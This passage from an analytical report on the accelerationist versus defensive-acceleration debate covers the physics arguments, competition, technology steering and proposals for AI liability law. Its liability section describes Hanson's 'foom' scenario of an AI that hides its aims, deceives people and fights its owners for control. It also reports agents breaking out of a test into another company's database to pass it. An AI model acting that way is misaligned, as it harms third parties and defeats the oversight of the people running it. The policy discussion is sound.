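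The Mythos case gives some support to the premise about restraint, because Anthropic decided that it had to hold back one of its own models. But Anthropic did so voluntarily, and the case does not show whether companies would do the same if it meant losing a race, or whether anyone else should have the power to make them.

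## Can technological acceleration be steered at all?

Anyone who argues about who should hold back a dangerous AI model assumes that somebody can. Effective accelerationists argued before d/acc existed that nobody can, at least not for long. Verdon told Manifold that progress is tied to the arrow of time and "inevitable", and that people cannot stop it. He expects some people to stay human, some to engineer their own genes and some to merge with machines, while other machines develop separately. If he is right, Buterin's traveller has no choice to make at the fork, because civilisation will go down every branch.

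### The argument, step by step

The founding e/acc notes of 2022 and Verdon's later interviews contain roughly this chain of reasoning.

1. Anything that keeps itself in order, from a cell to a city, has to take in usable energy and give off heat.
2. The environment keeps changing, so a system that lasts must predict what is coming. This makes surviving systems more complex and more intelligent.
3. Civilisation is a system of this kind, and so are companies and markets. Firms that use resources well attract more of them. Verdon considers capitalism "literally equivalent" to an artificial intelligence algorithm.
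4. Systems that capture more energy spread, and those that hold back fade out. This is what he means by "accelerate or die".
5. Growth is therefore good, and people should help it along. He measures it by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use.

The argument combines a claim about physics (matter tends to organise itself to use more energy), a claim about competition (those who hold back lose to those who don't) and a claim about morality (people ought to join the winning side). Any one of these could be true while the other two are false.

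### Does physics favour growth?

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. The textbook formula is *F* = *U* − *TS*, where *U* is the total energy, *T* the temperature and *S* the entropy, a measure of disorder. No one in this dispute denies that total entropy never falls, or that a living thing can therefore stay orderly only by taking in free energy and releasing heat into its surroundings.

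Verdon needs a stronger result, and in his writing about a "thermodynamic god" he has appealed to the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which the physicist Gavin Crooks proved in 1999. Suppose somebody pushes a microscopic system from one state to another and then runs the same process in reverse. Crooks showed that

*P*(forward, *W*) / *P*(reverse, −*W*) = exp[(*W* − Δ*F*) / *kT*],

where *W* is the work done, Δ*F* is the change in free energy and *k* is a constant. The difference *W* − Δ*F* is energy lost as heat, so a process that loses a lot of energy is extremely unlikely to undo itself. Experimenters have confirmed this by pulling single RNA molecules apart and letting them refold. In 2013 another physicist, Jeremy England, applied similar reasoning to living things and derived the least heat that a self-copying system must give off, given how fast it grows and how durable it is.

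Neither result implies that matter tends toward the arrangement that uses the most energy. Crooks's theorem compares a process with its own reverse and does not rank it against alternatives. England's figure is a minimum, and an organism gains nothing just by dissipating more energy. A forest fire releases in days the energy that the trees took decades to store, then goes out. Crocodiles use little energy for their size, and their lineage survived the extinction that killed most of the dinosaurs.

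Verdon also draws on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who describes living things as minimising their own surprise. In Friston's theory, "free energy" is a statistical quantity that measures how badly a system's internal model fits what it senses. Organisms try to make it small, whereas Verdon wants civilisation to capture as much thermodynamic free energy as possible. He told Manifold that the two are correlated, since good predictors find more fuel. That is often true, but it is a claim about biology and economics that needs testing case by case, and it does not follow from the second law of thermodynamics. Verdon says he is working on papers with people from Friston's school, which may make the link more precise.

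Even a proven tendency towards greater energy use would not settle the dispute with Buterin, because his programme is about which technologies come first, and thermodynamics has no bearing on that order. A vaccine factory and a missile factory both use energy, and a civilisation could climb the Kardashev scale with either one built first.

### Do the restrained always lose?

The argument from competition is much better, and it does not depend on the physics. Steve Hsu, who interviewed Verdon for Manifold, imagined a world in which one region slows AI down and another lets it develop unchecked. He expected the second region to make the first irrelevant. People who want to slow AI would therefore need a world government, since even one holdout the size of Singapore could win by continuing to develop it. Verdon added that some group would always rebel, so such a government would have to police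 every basement.

Buterin wrote in 2023 that in any universe with competition, civilisations where humans take a back seat would outperform those where humans insist on control. Verdon sees the same competitive pressure as the way life has always advanced, while Buterin considers it the main threat to human freedom.

The physicist Michael Nielsen thought Buterin had conceded too much. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023), he pointed out that chess is very competitive and computers play it far better than people, yet they show no sign of taking over the world championship, presumably because humans decide who may enter. Chess has a federation that can disqualify cheats, though, and states have nothing as effective. The example shows that rules can determine what competition rewards, but not that anyone could enforce such rules on AI.

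How far a country falls behind by holding back also depends on how long it holds back. Suppose two countries start level, and one grows more capable by 3 percent a year while the other manages 2 percent. After a century the faster country is about 2.65 times as capable, and the gap keeps widening. But if both grow at 3 percent and one pauses for two years, it stays about 6 percent behind. A short delay therefore sets a country back much less than permanent restraint, unless AI progress speeds up further AI progress. In that case, Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a small lead would grow. Verdon, who expects smooth progress with no sudden break, has less reason than most doomers to think a short delay would be fatal.

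He also compares civilisation to an investor, who can keep money safe by staying out of the market but can grow it only by taking calculated risks. Mathematicians have worked out how large such risks should be. On a repeated even-money bet with a 60 percent chance of winning, a gambler's wealth grows fastest in the long run if they stake 20 percent of it each time. A gambler who stakes everything each time has a higher expected return, but only a 0.6 percent chance of having any money left after ten rounds. If AI could end civilisation, as Buterin believes, then racing ahead with it is closer to staking everything, which conflicts with Verdon's own goal of persistence. He can avoid this conclusion only by denying the danger, so the dispute again depends on the doom premises.

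Competition would not correct the mistake either. In ordinary markets, reckless firms go bankrupt and careful rivals survive, but a catastrophe that killed everybody would kill the careful too, so they would gain nothing from their caution. This makes Verdon's forecast of a race more believable, though it doesn't give us a reason to welcome one.

### From what happens to what ought to happen

Verdon offers his physics as a replacement for the ethics common among effective altruists, many of whom want to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering. He told Manifold that pain is only a noisy signal that a creature is less likely to survive or reproduce. In his view, people who chase pleasure directly end up with slot machines, addictive video feeds and drugs. He would rather maximise persistence, which pain and pleasure measure imperfectly and which he believes physics can measure objectively.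 He compares critics who find this not human-centred enough to the people who shouted at Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre of the universe.

The standard objection, which goes back to David Hume, is that no facts about what happens imply what ought to happen. Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, raised it in an earlier debate with Verdon. According to a forum post, *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, Verdon said that evolution had hard-coded people's liking for friendship, and Leahy accused him of mixing "is" and "ought". The post defends Verdon, and it is right about that exchange, because he was explaining a preference and had not yet recommended one.

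He does go on to recommend one, and the objection applies to that recommendation. Evolution gave people sexual desire because it leads to children, but a couple who use contraception have not misunderstood what they want. Similarly, pain may have evolved because it aids survival, and people may still care about the pain itself. Someone who prefers human happiness to energy capture has not made a mistake comparable to the one Galileo corrected about where the Earth is.

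Hume's point removes the special authority that e/acc claims from science, but it does not refute e/acc, because every moral theory must start from a value that physics does not supply. The effective altruists cannot derive theirs from an equation any more than Verdon can. "Maximise persistence" is therefore one proposal among others, for people to judge by its consequences.

Leahy tested those consequences by asking whether e/acc should want to trigger false vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which space drops to a lower energy state, releasing enormous energy and destroying everything in its path. The question is fair to ask of anyone who uses energy as the measure of good, though the forum writer called it bad faith. Verdon could answer that such a collapse would leave nothing to persist, but he would then be treating persistence as the measure of good and energy as only a rough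 guide to it.

Even persistence does not seem to be Verdon's deepest value. He described his nightmare, a world government with a single AI, and said, "I would rather die than let that outcome happen." Under his official theory, such a world is bad because he expects an asteroid to destroy it. But he also called it "no way to live", a judgement about freedom that requires no physics and that Buterin would share.

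### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The case for steering starts from a position fairly close to Verdon's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could affect how fast different technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. His example was molecular nanotechnology, where he wanted defensive systems in place before many independent powers had offensive ones. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he went further and conjectured that humanity will eventually acquire every important technological capability unless research effectively stops.

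So Bostrom could grant that people will explore every branch and still care about the sequence. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year *S*, protection against it arrives later, in year *D*, and during the gap the chance of disaster runs at *h* per year. The chance of disaster before protection arrives is

1 − exp[−*h* × (*D* − *S*)].

If *h* is 2 percent and the gap is ten years, the chance is about 18 percent. Halving the gap lowers it to about 9.5 percent, and the chance is zero if protection comes first and works. People can close the gap by bringing *D* forward or pushing *S* back. Buterin much prefers bringing *D* forward, which doesn't require anyone to stop anything. Competition between states is therefore a weaker objection to d/acc than to a ban on AI, since a country does not fall behind by developing vaccines and secure software faster.

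Hsu put a similar point to Verdon on Manifold, saying that AI safety advocates would accept as much variety as they could get if they could reduce the risk of outcomes that go very badly for humans. Verdon replied that nobody can reduce that risk while keeping the variety, because disruptive inventions also come from the extremes of the distribution, and cutting off the extremes will "crystallize the current system".

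His answer holds if nobody can tell dangerous experiments from promising ones in advance. Often nobody can, which is one reason the boundary of "defence" is blurry, as Buterin admits. But sometimes the difference is clear from the start. Trying to make a virus more contagious carries a different kind of risk from trying to clean indoor air, and a funder can refuse the first without discouraging the second. The two men's disagreement depends partly on how much of technology can be sorted this way in advance, which neither has measured.

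Verdon's better objection is the founding notes' argument that a central authority has too little information about what it governs. He adds that governments adapt slowly because nothing eliminates dysfunctional ones the way bankruptcy eliminates companies. He used to oppose all centralisation but told Manifold that some balance is important. He argues that because little information can reach a central authority, it should exercise only a little control. His model is the Federal Reserve, which sets one number and leaves the rest to companies.

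This principle rules out detailed plans for which laboratory should build what. It leaves room for other kinds of steering, and one of them, a carbon price, fits his description almost exactly. It is a single number that changes millions of decisions without requiring the government to understand any of them. Nielsen mentions it as an example of altering a market so that the pursuit of profit produces better results. He also notes that safety and security are often public goods, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of them. Nielsen considers it a key problem that Buterin never specifies which changes to the market he wants. The gap is serious, because a carbon price can be charged per tonne of carbon dioxide, but nobody has proposed an equivalent unit for how far a technology favours defence.

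Buterin has seen how hard it is to discourage things without a central authority. He advised Gitcoin Grants, which funds projects in the Ethereum community through quadratic funding, a formula that gives extra weight to projects with many small donors. In the fourth round, some of the highest earners were Twitter influencers, and people disputed their value to the community. Buterin proposed letting donors in the next round also pay a dollar to reduce a project's funding. Lots of people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised groups handle rewards far better than punishments, which explains why d/acc began as a list of things to build. His conclusion also suggests that liability and the compute pause, which he added later, will be harder to reconcile with decentralisation.

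### Technologies that people gave up, delayed or redirected

Nielsen thinks humans are "actually quite good" at giving up dangerous technologies, even when enormously profitable industries depend on them. His examples are asbestos, lead in fuel, the pesticide DDT, and CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer. But giving up three of these has been slow or incomplete. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. Several large countries still use asbestos. The treaty that restricts DDT makes a sensible exception that lets governments spray it against malaria.

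Accelerationists can fairly reply that these were easy cases. Each product had substitutes, and a country that kept using it gained no power over its neighbours. AI might give its owner great power, so the useful precedents are cases where someone stood to gain from cheating.

The closest example to a clean success in steering a technology was a small one. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on safety rules, and most of the work resumed. A large biotechnology industry still developed after the delay. But few people had the skills to do the experiments, most of them knew one another, and the pause was short.

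Biological weapons are a more troubling case, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban and secretly built the largest programme in history. This supports Verdon's claim to Manifold that if America and China agreed to pause AI, both would secretly carry on. Still, most countries did not develop biological weapons, so the Soviet violation does not show that the ban achieved nothing.

Nuclear weapons offer the strongest evidence that restraint can hold when the stakes are high. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Buterin allowed that restraint sometimes holds for a while, and gave as examples nuclear non-proliferation and European food, which he considers healthier than American food.

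Restraint has held in these two examples for different reasons. A country that permits fewer additives in its bread does not risk conquest by a country that permits more, so it faces little competitive pressure to loosen its rules. Nuclear weapons matter greatly to the balance of power, but making them takes scarce materials and large plants that inspectors and satellites can find. Restraint seems to last where cheating brings little advantage or where cheats are easy to catch. Cheating on AI limits would bring a substantial advantage, and whether cheats would be easy to catch depends largely on the chips.

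Andreessen, himself an accelerationist, supplies another example. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), he compares today's worries about AI to the old debates about nuclear power, and in his manifesto he blamed excessive caution for the failure to build civilian reactors. If he is right, frightened people spent decades holding back one of the most energy-rich technologies ever invented, in competing countries that would have profited from it. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the drive to capture energy always wins. It is also a warning to Buterin, because in Andreessen's account the public successfully steered the technology in the wrong direction.

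There is less evidence that d/acc itself has redirected anything. In January 2025 Buterin listed a year of progress on open-source vaccines, awareness of indoor air quality, prediction markets as sources of information, and government identity schemes that use zero-knowledge proofs. Much of this work began before he named the programme, and nobody can say how much would have happened without it.

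### The debate of March 2026

Buterin and Verdon began their debate on the a16z crypto podcast with physics, spending more than twenty minutes on the chapters "Thermodynamics and first principles" and "Acceleration, entropy, and civilization". The next chapter, "The core disagreement", lasts about four minutes. They then compared e/acc with d/acc and spent nearly eighteen minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that runs locally before discussing whether anyone should slow AI down.

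In its notes for the April rebroadcast, a16z described the subject as whether AI progress "can or should be steered". Buterin is far more confident that it should be steered than that it can be. According to Coinlive, relaying a report by PANews, he said in the debate that reaching human-level AI in eight years would be safer than in four, but questioned whether humanity can choose the slower path. He also said more computing power cannot speed up the kind of progress that takes account of people and their circumstances. His example was an American city where some residents build advanced technology while others are homeless, which he called "extremely imbalanced acceleration".

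Buterin granted the accelerationists a good deal. He doubts that the world can coordinate on the speed of technological development, and his case for d/acc rests on the hope that the world can still influence its direction.

Verdon, from the other side of the debate, told Manifold later that year that some regulation of AI might eventually make sense, though he thinks every current proposal has the wrong scope and prefers none until people understand the technology better. He also said that "Beff Jezos" began as an "instrumental character". Online arguments reward extremes, so he deliberately took the position opposite the prevailing one. *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, a long commentary, had already used the name "Actually Based Beff Jezos" for a more analytical figure than the one on Twitter. That more analytical figure is the one worth answering, and he does not believe that steering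 is impossible.

### What would follow if nobody could steer

If he did believe it, his objection to d/acc would be far more damaging than a complaint about caution. A critic who calls Buterin too cautious accepts that people can influence which technologies arrive first, and objects only to his choices. Buterin could respond by adjusting the programme, for instance by dropping the compute pause or putting more money into AI. But if intentions make no difference to the order, d/acc would be empty however he adjusted it, because "build defences first" would be either advice that nobody could follow or a description of what was going to happen anyway.

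But this would leave e/acc without a purpose as well. If progress will come at its own pace whatever people do, doomers cannot slow it, nobody needs to oppose them, and e/acc cannot speed it up. Verdon could reply, as he did to Manifold, that individuals still choose whether to take part or be left behind. That gives people a reason to join in, but it does not explain why he should worry that over-regulation would keep the world from its best future.

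In fact he talks as if technology can be steered. He told the same interviewers that the world is "way more steerable than you think" and that he wants to influence American policy, public opinion and the "tech tree" itself. He spends time on philosophy because shared beliefs direct money and talent, which in turn direct technology. He thinks his movement has already had one success against over-regulation. He said that without his optimism, the kind of chip his company is developing might not have appeared for another twenty years. If so, one founder's optimism brought a technology forward by two decades, which amounts to differential development.

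Verdon can still hold that founders and investors steer technology well and governments steer it badly. This is a respectable position, and the information argument supports it. It is compatible with most of d/acc, because Buterin also wants builders with convictions to choose what they build, but it conflicts with the two parts of Buterin's programme that need the force of law.

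## Would liability for AI harm strengthen defence or choke open development?

Liability is the milder of Buterin's two proposals, the other being the compute pause. It leaves people free to build what they like but makes them pay if it hurts somebody. Buterin liked that the rule is general, so lawmakers would not have to rewrite it every time engineers change how they train models. He admitted that it would not reach the militaries he worries about most.

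### Whom Buterin would make liable

Buterin would place liability on users first, because they decide what an AI does, while its developer often cannot foresee how people will use it. If users had to pay for harm, they would want what he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", meaning tools that keep responding to the person operating them. They would avoid autonomous systems that might do something catastrophic unasked. He also expected user liability to have fewer side effects than developer liability, because a company that fears paying for its customers' behaviour has reasons to keep its model secret, check everyone's identity, watch what they do and shut out whole regions of the world.

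Many users have little money, though, and some are anonymous. Buterin thought people made too much of this because the average customer is still worth suing, so developers would profit from selling products that are unlikely to get their customers sued. But he accepted that somebody with money must have a reason to be careful, so he also considered liability for deployers, the companies that offer an AI as a service, and for developers, who build it.

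Open-weights models complicate liability because anyone can run one without a deployer, and the developer cannot control what happens to it after release. Buterin thought this problem was manageable. He expected the most powerful models to be closed, and thought that if they were open, deployer liability would do little good but also little harm. He added that people who want an open model to do something forbidden often have to retrain it a little first, which slows them down.

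He suggested thinking of liability as a "tax" on control. People could build things they do not control, but if they kept control, they would have to use some of it (20 percent, in his illustration) for public purposes. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for misuse and cut customers off, so the law can require it to. A company that publishes the weights gives up that power and would have less liability. This fits d/acc because it rewards people for dispersing power, but a company with a dangerous model could also reduce its legal risk by releasing the model to everyone.

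Buterin's most original proposal is to extend liability to the owners and operators of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, such as machines in a data centre or laboratory. This would give people all over the world a reason to secure their computers and biology equipment, even if the AI's developer were bankrupt or in another country. It also looks unfair, because a hospital whose old computers were hijacked would be both a victim and a defendant. The law already does something similar when hackers steal data. Equifax, an American credit agency, agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million after a breach exposed the records of about 147 million people. Buterin's rule would go further, because Equifax paid for failing to protect people whose data it held, while equipment owners would pay for harm to strangers.

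He warned against imposing liability everywhere, because ordinary freedom lets "the little guy" innovate without fear of lawsuits. He wanted liability only where society needs a stronger push towards security. He did not say how careful a defendant would have to be to avoid it, or how much anyone should pay, and most of the dispute is about those details.

### Why a developer with little money takes too little care

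Courts use two main standards to decide who pays for harm. Under negligence, which covers most car accidents, people pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947: a defendant is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. American law applies it to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has done the most detailed work on using tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, against catastrophic AI risk. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that strict liability should also apply to building frontier AI.

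Both standards fail if the defendant is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay. Suppose a developer has $1 million in assets and a model with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm. A $500,000 precaution would remove the risk.

Suppose a developer with $1 million in assets could spend $500,000 to eliminate a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 million, so society gains if the developer spends the money. But the developer can lose only the $1 million it owns, which makes its own expected loss $1,000, and it will not spend $500,000 to avoid that. A negligence rule would not change this, because a court would find the developer careless under Hand's formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm, but could still collect only $1 million.

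| Who bears the loss | Expected cost of skipping the precaution | Worth $500,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1 million | Yes |
| The developer, uninsured | $1,000 | No |
| The developer, required to insure for $100 million | About $100,000 | No |
| The developer, required to insure for $1 billion | About $1 million | Yes |
| A deployer with billions in assets | $1 million | Yes |

Compulsory insurance replaces a small chance of ruin with an annual premium. An insurer that covers the whole $1 billion must charge about $1 million, plus its own costs, unless the developer takes the precaution, so the developer saves money by taking it. In this example, the cover has to exceed about $500 million to give the developer a reason to take the precaution, so a token requirement would add paperwork without improving safety. The insurer must also be able to check that the developer took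 the precaution. Steam boiler insurers in nineteenth-century America sent inspectors to do this, but neural networks are harder to inspect than boilers.

Holding deployers liable would have the same effect. A large cloud company that could lose the full $1 billion would refuse the model or pay the developer to fix it. This requires no new insurance market, but it fails when people download the weights and run the model themselves, without a deployer.

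### Harms too large for anyone to pay

No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, and no court would exist to order payment. Weil and Robin Hanson, an economist who is less worried than most AI safety advocates about a sudden AI takeover, both propose charging for near misses instead.

Hanson, in *Foom Liability*, considers "foom", a scenario in which an AI rapidly improves itself, hides its aims and escapes control. For every such disaster, he argues, there should be many failures that stop short, for example because the AI tries to hide its plans and does it badly. He would make owners strictly liable for these, require insurance, and set damages at

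*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*,

where *H* is the harm to victims, *M* is a minimum amount, *F* is a multiplier above one, and *N* counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, had negligent monitors, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, and stole other people's property. If *M* is $1 million and *F* is 2, a failure that does $1 million of damage with none of the signs costs $2 million. With four it costs $32 million, and with all eight it costs $512 million.

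A recent case shows how this might work. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) recounts how, in 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to pass the test. A court might find three signs in this case: agency, a wide range of tasks and theft. On the same numbers, OpenAI would owe at least $8 million, even if Hugging Face had lost almost nothing.

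Hanson offered this as a compromise that would bring large benefits if the risk is high and cost little if it is low, since owners of well-behaved AI would rarely pay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose views on AI risk are about as far from Hanson's as anyone's, said he could see it helping if governments enforced it worldwide, which is a big condition. The effect also depends on how much insurance the law requires. A reply on the forum LessWrong, also called *Foom Liability*, recommends cover of $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious laboratories. Its writer at first took Hanson's idea for a near-total ban on human-level AI, but later decided it was a modest improvement on any likely pause.

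Weil's remedy is punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as a deterrent. The podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024) covers the argument at length. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of a failure that costs $10 million and a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The failure adds $100,000 to the expected harm and the disaster adds $1 million. Nobody could collect for the disaster, so a developer who pays only ordinary damages bears less than a tenth of the risk it creates. If the court adds $100 million whenever the smaller failure happens, the developer faces a 1 percent chance of paying $110 million, so its expected payment is $1.1 million, equal to the whole expected harm.

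The calculation works only if somebody knows whether the chance of disaster was one in a million or one in a billion. Verdon complains that nobody can test the doom premises, and under Weil's rule, lawyers would argue about them in front of a jury. Hanson avoids this by counting visible warning signs, but someone still has to choose *M* and *F*, and a legislator's choice would depend on how dangerous she thinks AI is.

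Lawyers who take AI risk seriously also disagree about how much liability can do. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) answered Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation is in place. Ramakrishnan has since defended negligence liability, with qualifications, as a way to govern the release of large models, in the Yale Journal on Regulation. For open developers, the liability standard probably matters more than the choice of target.

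### What lawsuits do to small and open developers

Accelerationists have three main objections to AI liability. They developed these mostly against particular bills, so the objections apply only partly to Buterin's position, especially since he prefers to hold users liable. The first objection is that lawsuits deter small developers and people who release their models for free.

A defendant pays legal fees even if it wins, and a few hundred thousand dollars is trivial for Google but ruinous for a small start-up. The example above leaves out these fees, so it seems to suggest that liability barely affects a developer with only $1 million to lose. Requiring insurance, the obvious remedy for defendants who can't pay damages, adds to the burden. Full cover in the example costs about $1 million a year before any precaution, which is everything the developer owns. An insurance requirement that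 makes a small developer careful can therefore also put it out of business.

An accelerationist can add an argument from Andreessen's manifesto. If innovators capture only about 2 percent of the value they create, as Nordhaus estimated, then strict liability makes them pay for all of the harm though they keep little of the benefit. Suppose an open model is worth $40 million to society, and its developer earns 2 percent of that, or $800,000. If the expected harm is $1 million, society gains $39 million from the release, but a developer who must pay for all the harm would lose $200,000 and so would not release it. This is a serious argument against strict liability for open models, and Buterin, who worries that markets pay too little for public goods, ought to find it persuasive. It has much less force against negligence liability, because a careful developer pays no damages.

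Liability has already threatened the supply of vaccines, a technology that d/acc particularly wants. In the early 1980s American parents sued the makers of the whooping cough vaccine over brain damage that later research mostly did not trace to the vaccine. Several makers quit, prices rose and officials feared shortages. In 1986 Congress set up a fund, paid for by a small tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without requiring proof of fault. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) compares such a fund for AI agents with ordinary lawsuits and with immunity for companies that accept outside audits. A fund would protect small developers and pay victims, but it would deter carelessness only if careless developers paid more into it.

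Open-weights developers cannot monitor how people use a released model, or correct or withdraw it, so a rule that makes developers pay for misuse costs them more than it costs a closed competitor with an equally capable model. An insurer would also struggle to price uses that nobody can see. Buterin's preferences help these developers, because user liability does not fall on them and the tax on control is lighter for developers with less control.

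His forecast that the most powerful models would be closed has held up so far, though the gap between closed and open models matters too. *AI #179 Part 2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that by mid-2026 the White House considered strong open Chinese models such as Kimi K3 a security risk. American courts could do little to their developers, so if liability discouraged only American open models, people would probably download Chinese ones, and the world would be no safer. This is the strongest argument for Buterin's hijacked-equipment rule, which would still protect an American power station from a model trained abroad.

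### Where does responsibility for misuse stop?

The second objection is that if developers are liable for what other people do with their models, their responsibility has no clear limit, because a model that can write software can also write malware, and one that can answer chemistry questions can also help a poisoner.

In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Principles for Product Liability with Application to AI*, one critic asked whether its approach would have made the attacks of 11 September 2001 bankrupt Boeing, which built the aircraft. A defender calculated that with about 3,000 deaths and a typical life insurance payment of $150,000, Boeing would have owed around half a billion dollars, which a company worth $150 billion could afford. But American regulators usually value a life at more than $10 million, which would bring the total to over $30 billion before counting the buildings.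 Victims did sue Boeing, and in 2003 a federal judge in New York let their claims go ahead on the theory that it should have built cockpit doors that hijackers could not force.

The defenders answered that each party should have a list of reasonable precautions and be liable only if it skipped them. They conceded that the list would be imperfect, but thought it better than holding one party liable for everything, which would leave the others with no reason to take care. Such a list does limit liability and would work for cockpit doors, but for AI somebody has to write it and keep it current, a role that starts to resemble a regulator's.

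In practice, liability may not extend far enough to protect safety, the opposite of what accelerationists fear. The Institute for Law & AI points out that courts may treat a criminal's deliberate misuse as an intervening cause that breaks the causal link to the developer. Developers who could have kept a dangerous system out of the wrong hands might then pay nothing, while liability hardly deters criminals, who already know they are breaking the law. A reasonable compromise would hold developers responsible for misuse they could have foreseen and prevented at low cost. A closed developer can often prevent misuse by cutting off a customer, but an open developer can usually prevent it only before release.

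### A replacement for licensing, or the first step towards it?

The third objection is that a rule covering only the richest companies today sets a precedent, because a future legislature or agency can lower the threshold. Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes AI risk very seriously, met this argument again in 2026 over the FRONTIER Act, a bill from two House members. The first analysis he saw concluded that the bill would not kill open source, but condemned it because a regulator could move its thresholds. He replied that no bill can deal with catastrophic risks and also guarantee every open release, whatever happens. He also argued, about another bill, that a government determined to ban open models already has the tools to do so.

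His first point is right, but it doesn't answer people who would rather have no bill. Many of them would accept liability because they see it as the alternative to such a bill. A licensing agency decides in advance who may build, whereas a court decides afterwards who did damage. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) reprints a 2023 Senate hearing in which the Republican senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up serving the interests they are supposed to watch, and proposed letting injured people sue instead.

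Free-market organisations make a narrower case. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Risks of AI Specific Liability Regimes* argues that courts should apply existing principles to AI, and opposes a separate body of law that treats the technology as suspect. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, also prefers existing laws on fraud and product safety, because waiting preserves the option to regulate later with better information. Buterin can therefore fairly claim libertarian support for liability in general, but not for new duties on the owners of hijacked equipment, nor can Weil claim it for much larger punitive damages.

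In September 2026 David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI adviser, publicly made the same trade. Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed slowing the most advanced AI. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told them to go ahead, but to stop demanding an approval process that would override product liability. Sacks is not a doomer, and told CBS News the same month that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). If he can support liability without accepting the doom premises, Buterin's support for it does not show that he has conceded them.

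Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, replied that aviation has both regulation and liability and needs both. He had told Hawley in 2023 that litigation can take a decade or more. That delay is a particular problem for Buterin, who proposed liability for a world with perhaps five years left. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit works long before the verdict. That is true for a company that expects to be around and solvent when the verdict comes, but one that thinks it is racing to superintelligence may not care much about a judgment in 2036.

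### California's SB 1047

California came close to testing several of these arguments in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, as well as companies that spent more than $10 million retraining such a model. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that developers would have had to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. This duty of reasonable care is a negligence standard. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) adds that a developer would face civil penalties only after actual harm or an imminent threat, though a court could order it to fix an unreasonable risk sooner.

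The bill's opponents included OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen's firm a16z, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). The Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi warned that it would hurt innovation. Elon Musk supported it, and the State Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic decided the benefits "likely outweigh the costs" after Wiener accepted several of its amendments.

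Many opponents called the bill a threat to open source. Wiener answered that the thresholds exempted most small start-ups, and Buterin agreed that the objection was wrong, since even Meta's open Llama 3 was probably below them. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the largest Llama 3 model, less than half the computing threshold, so the objection was weak in 2024. It was stronger for later years, because Llama 3's successors might well have crossed the threshold. Meta would then have had a duty of reasonable care that covered versions other people had retrained for less than $10 million. If Meta had stopped publishing weights as a result, the start-ups that built on them would have suffered even if they were never sued.

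The precedent objection is partly right here too. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold for computing operations, as critics feared, but lowering the $100 million floor would have required another law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he argued that the bill could give people a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models, while smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Buterin reached a similar judgement three months later, calling the bill "overfitted to the present-day situation". The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained its V3 model for about $6 million, and newer models such as OpenAI's o1 were shifting costs from training to use. V3 took roughly a thirtieth of the computing needed to fall under the bill, so within months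 the bill would have missed one of the most powerful models, which it was meant to cover.

Buterin and Newsom were right about the threshold, but it also protected small developers. Liability without a threshold would stay relevant for longer and apply to every developer. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarises Weil's proposed compromise, in which the required insurance would grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A small model that was good at designing viruses would need much more cover than a large one that wrote poetry. This targets danger more precisely than a limit on spending, but somebody would have to measure dangerous capabilities and decide how much cover each one requires, which brings back part of the regulator that libertarians hoped to avoid.

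### The law in late 2026

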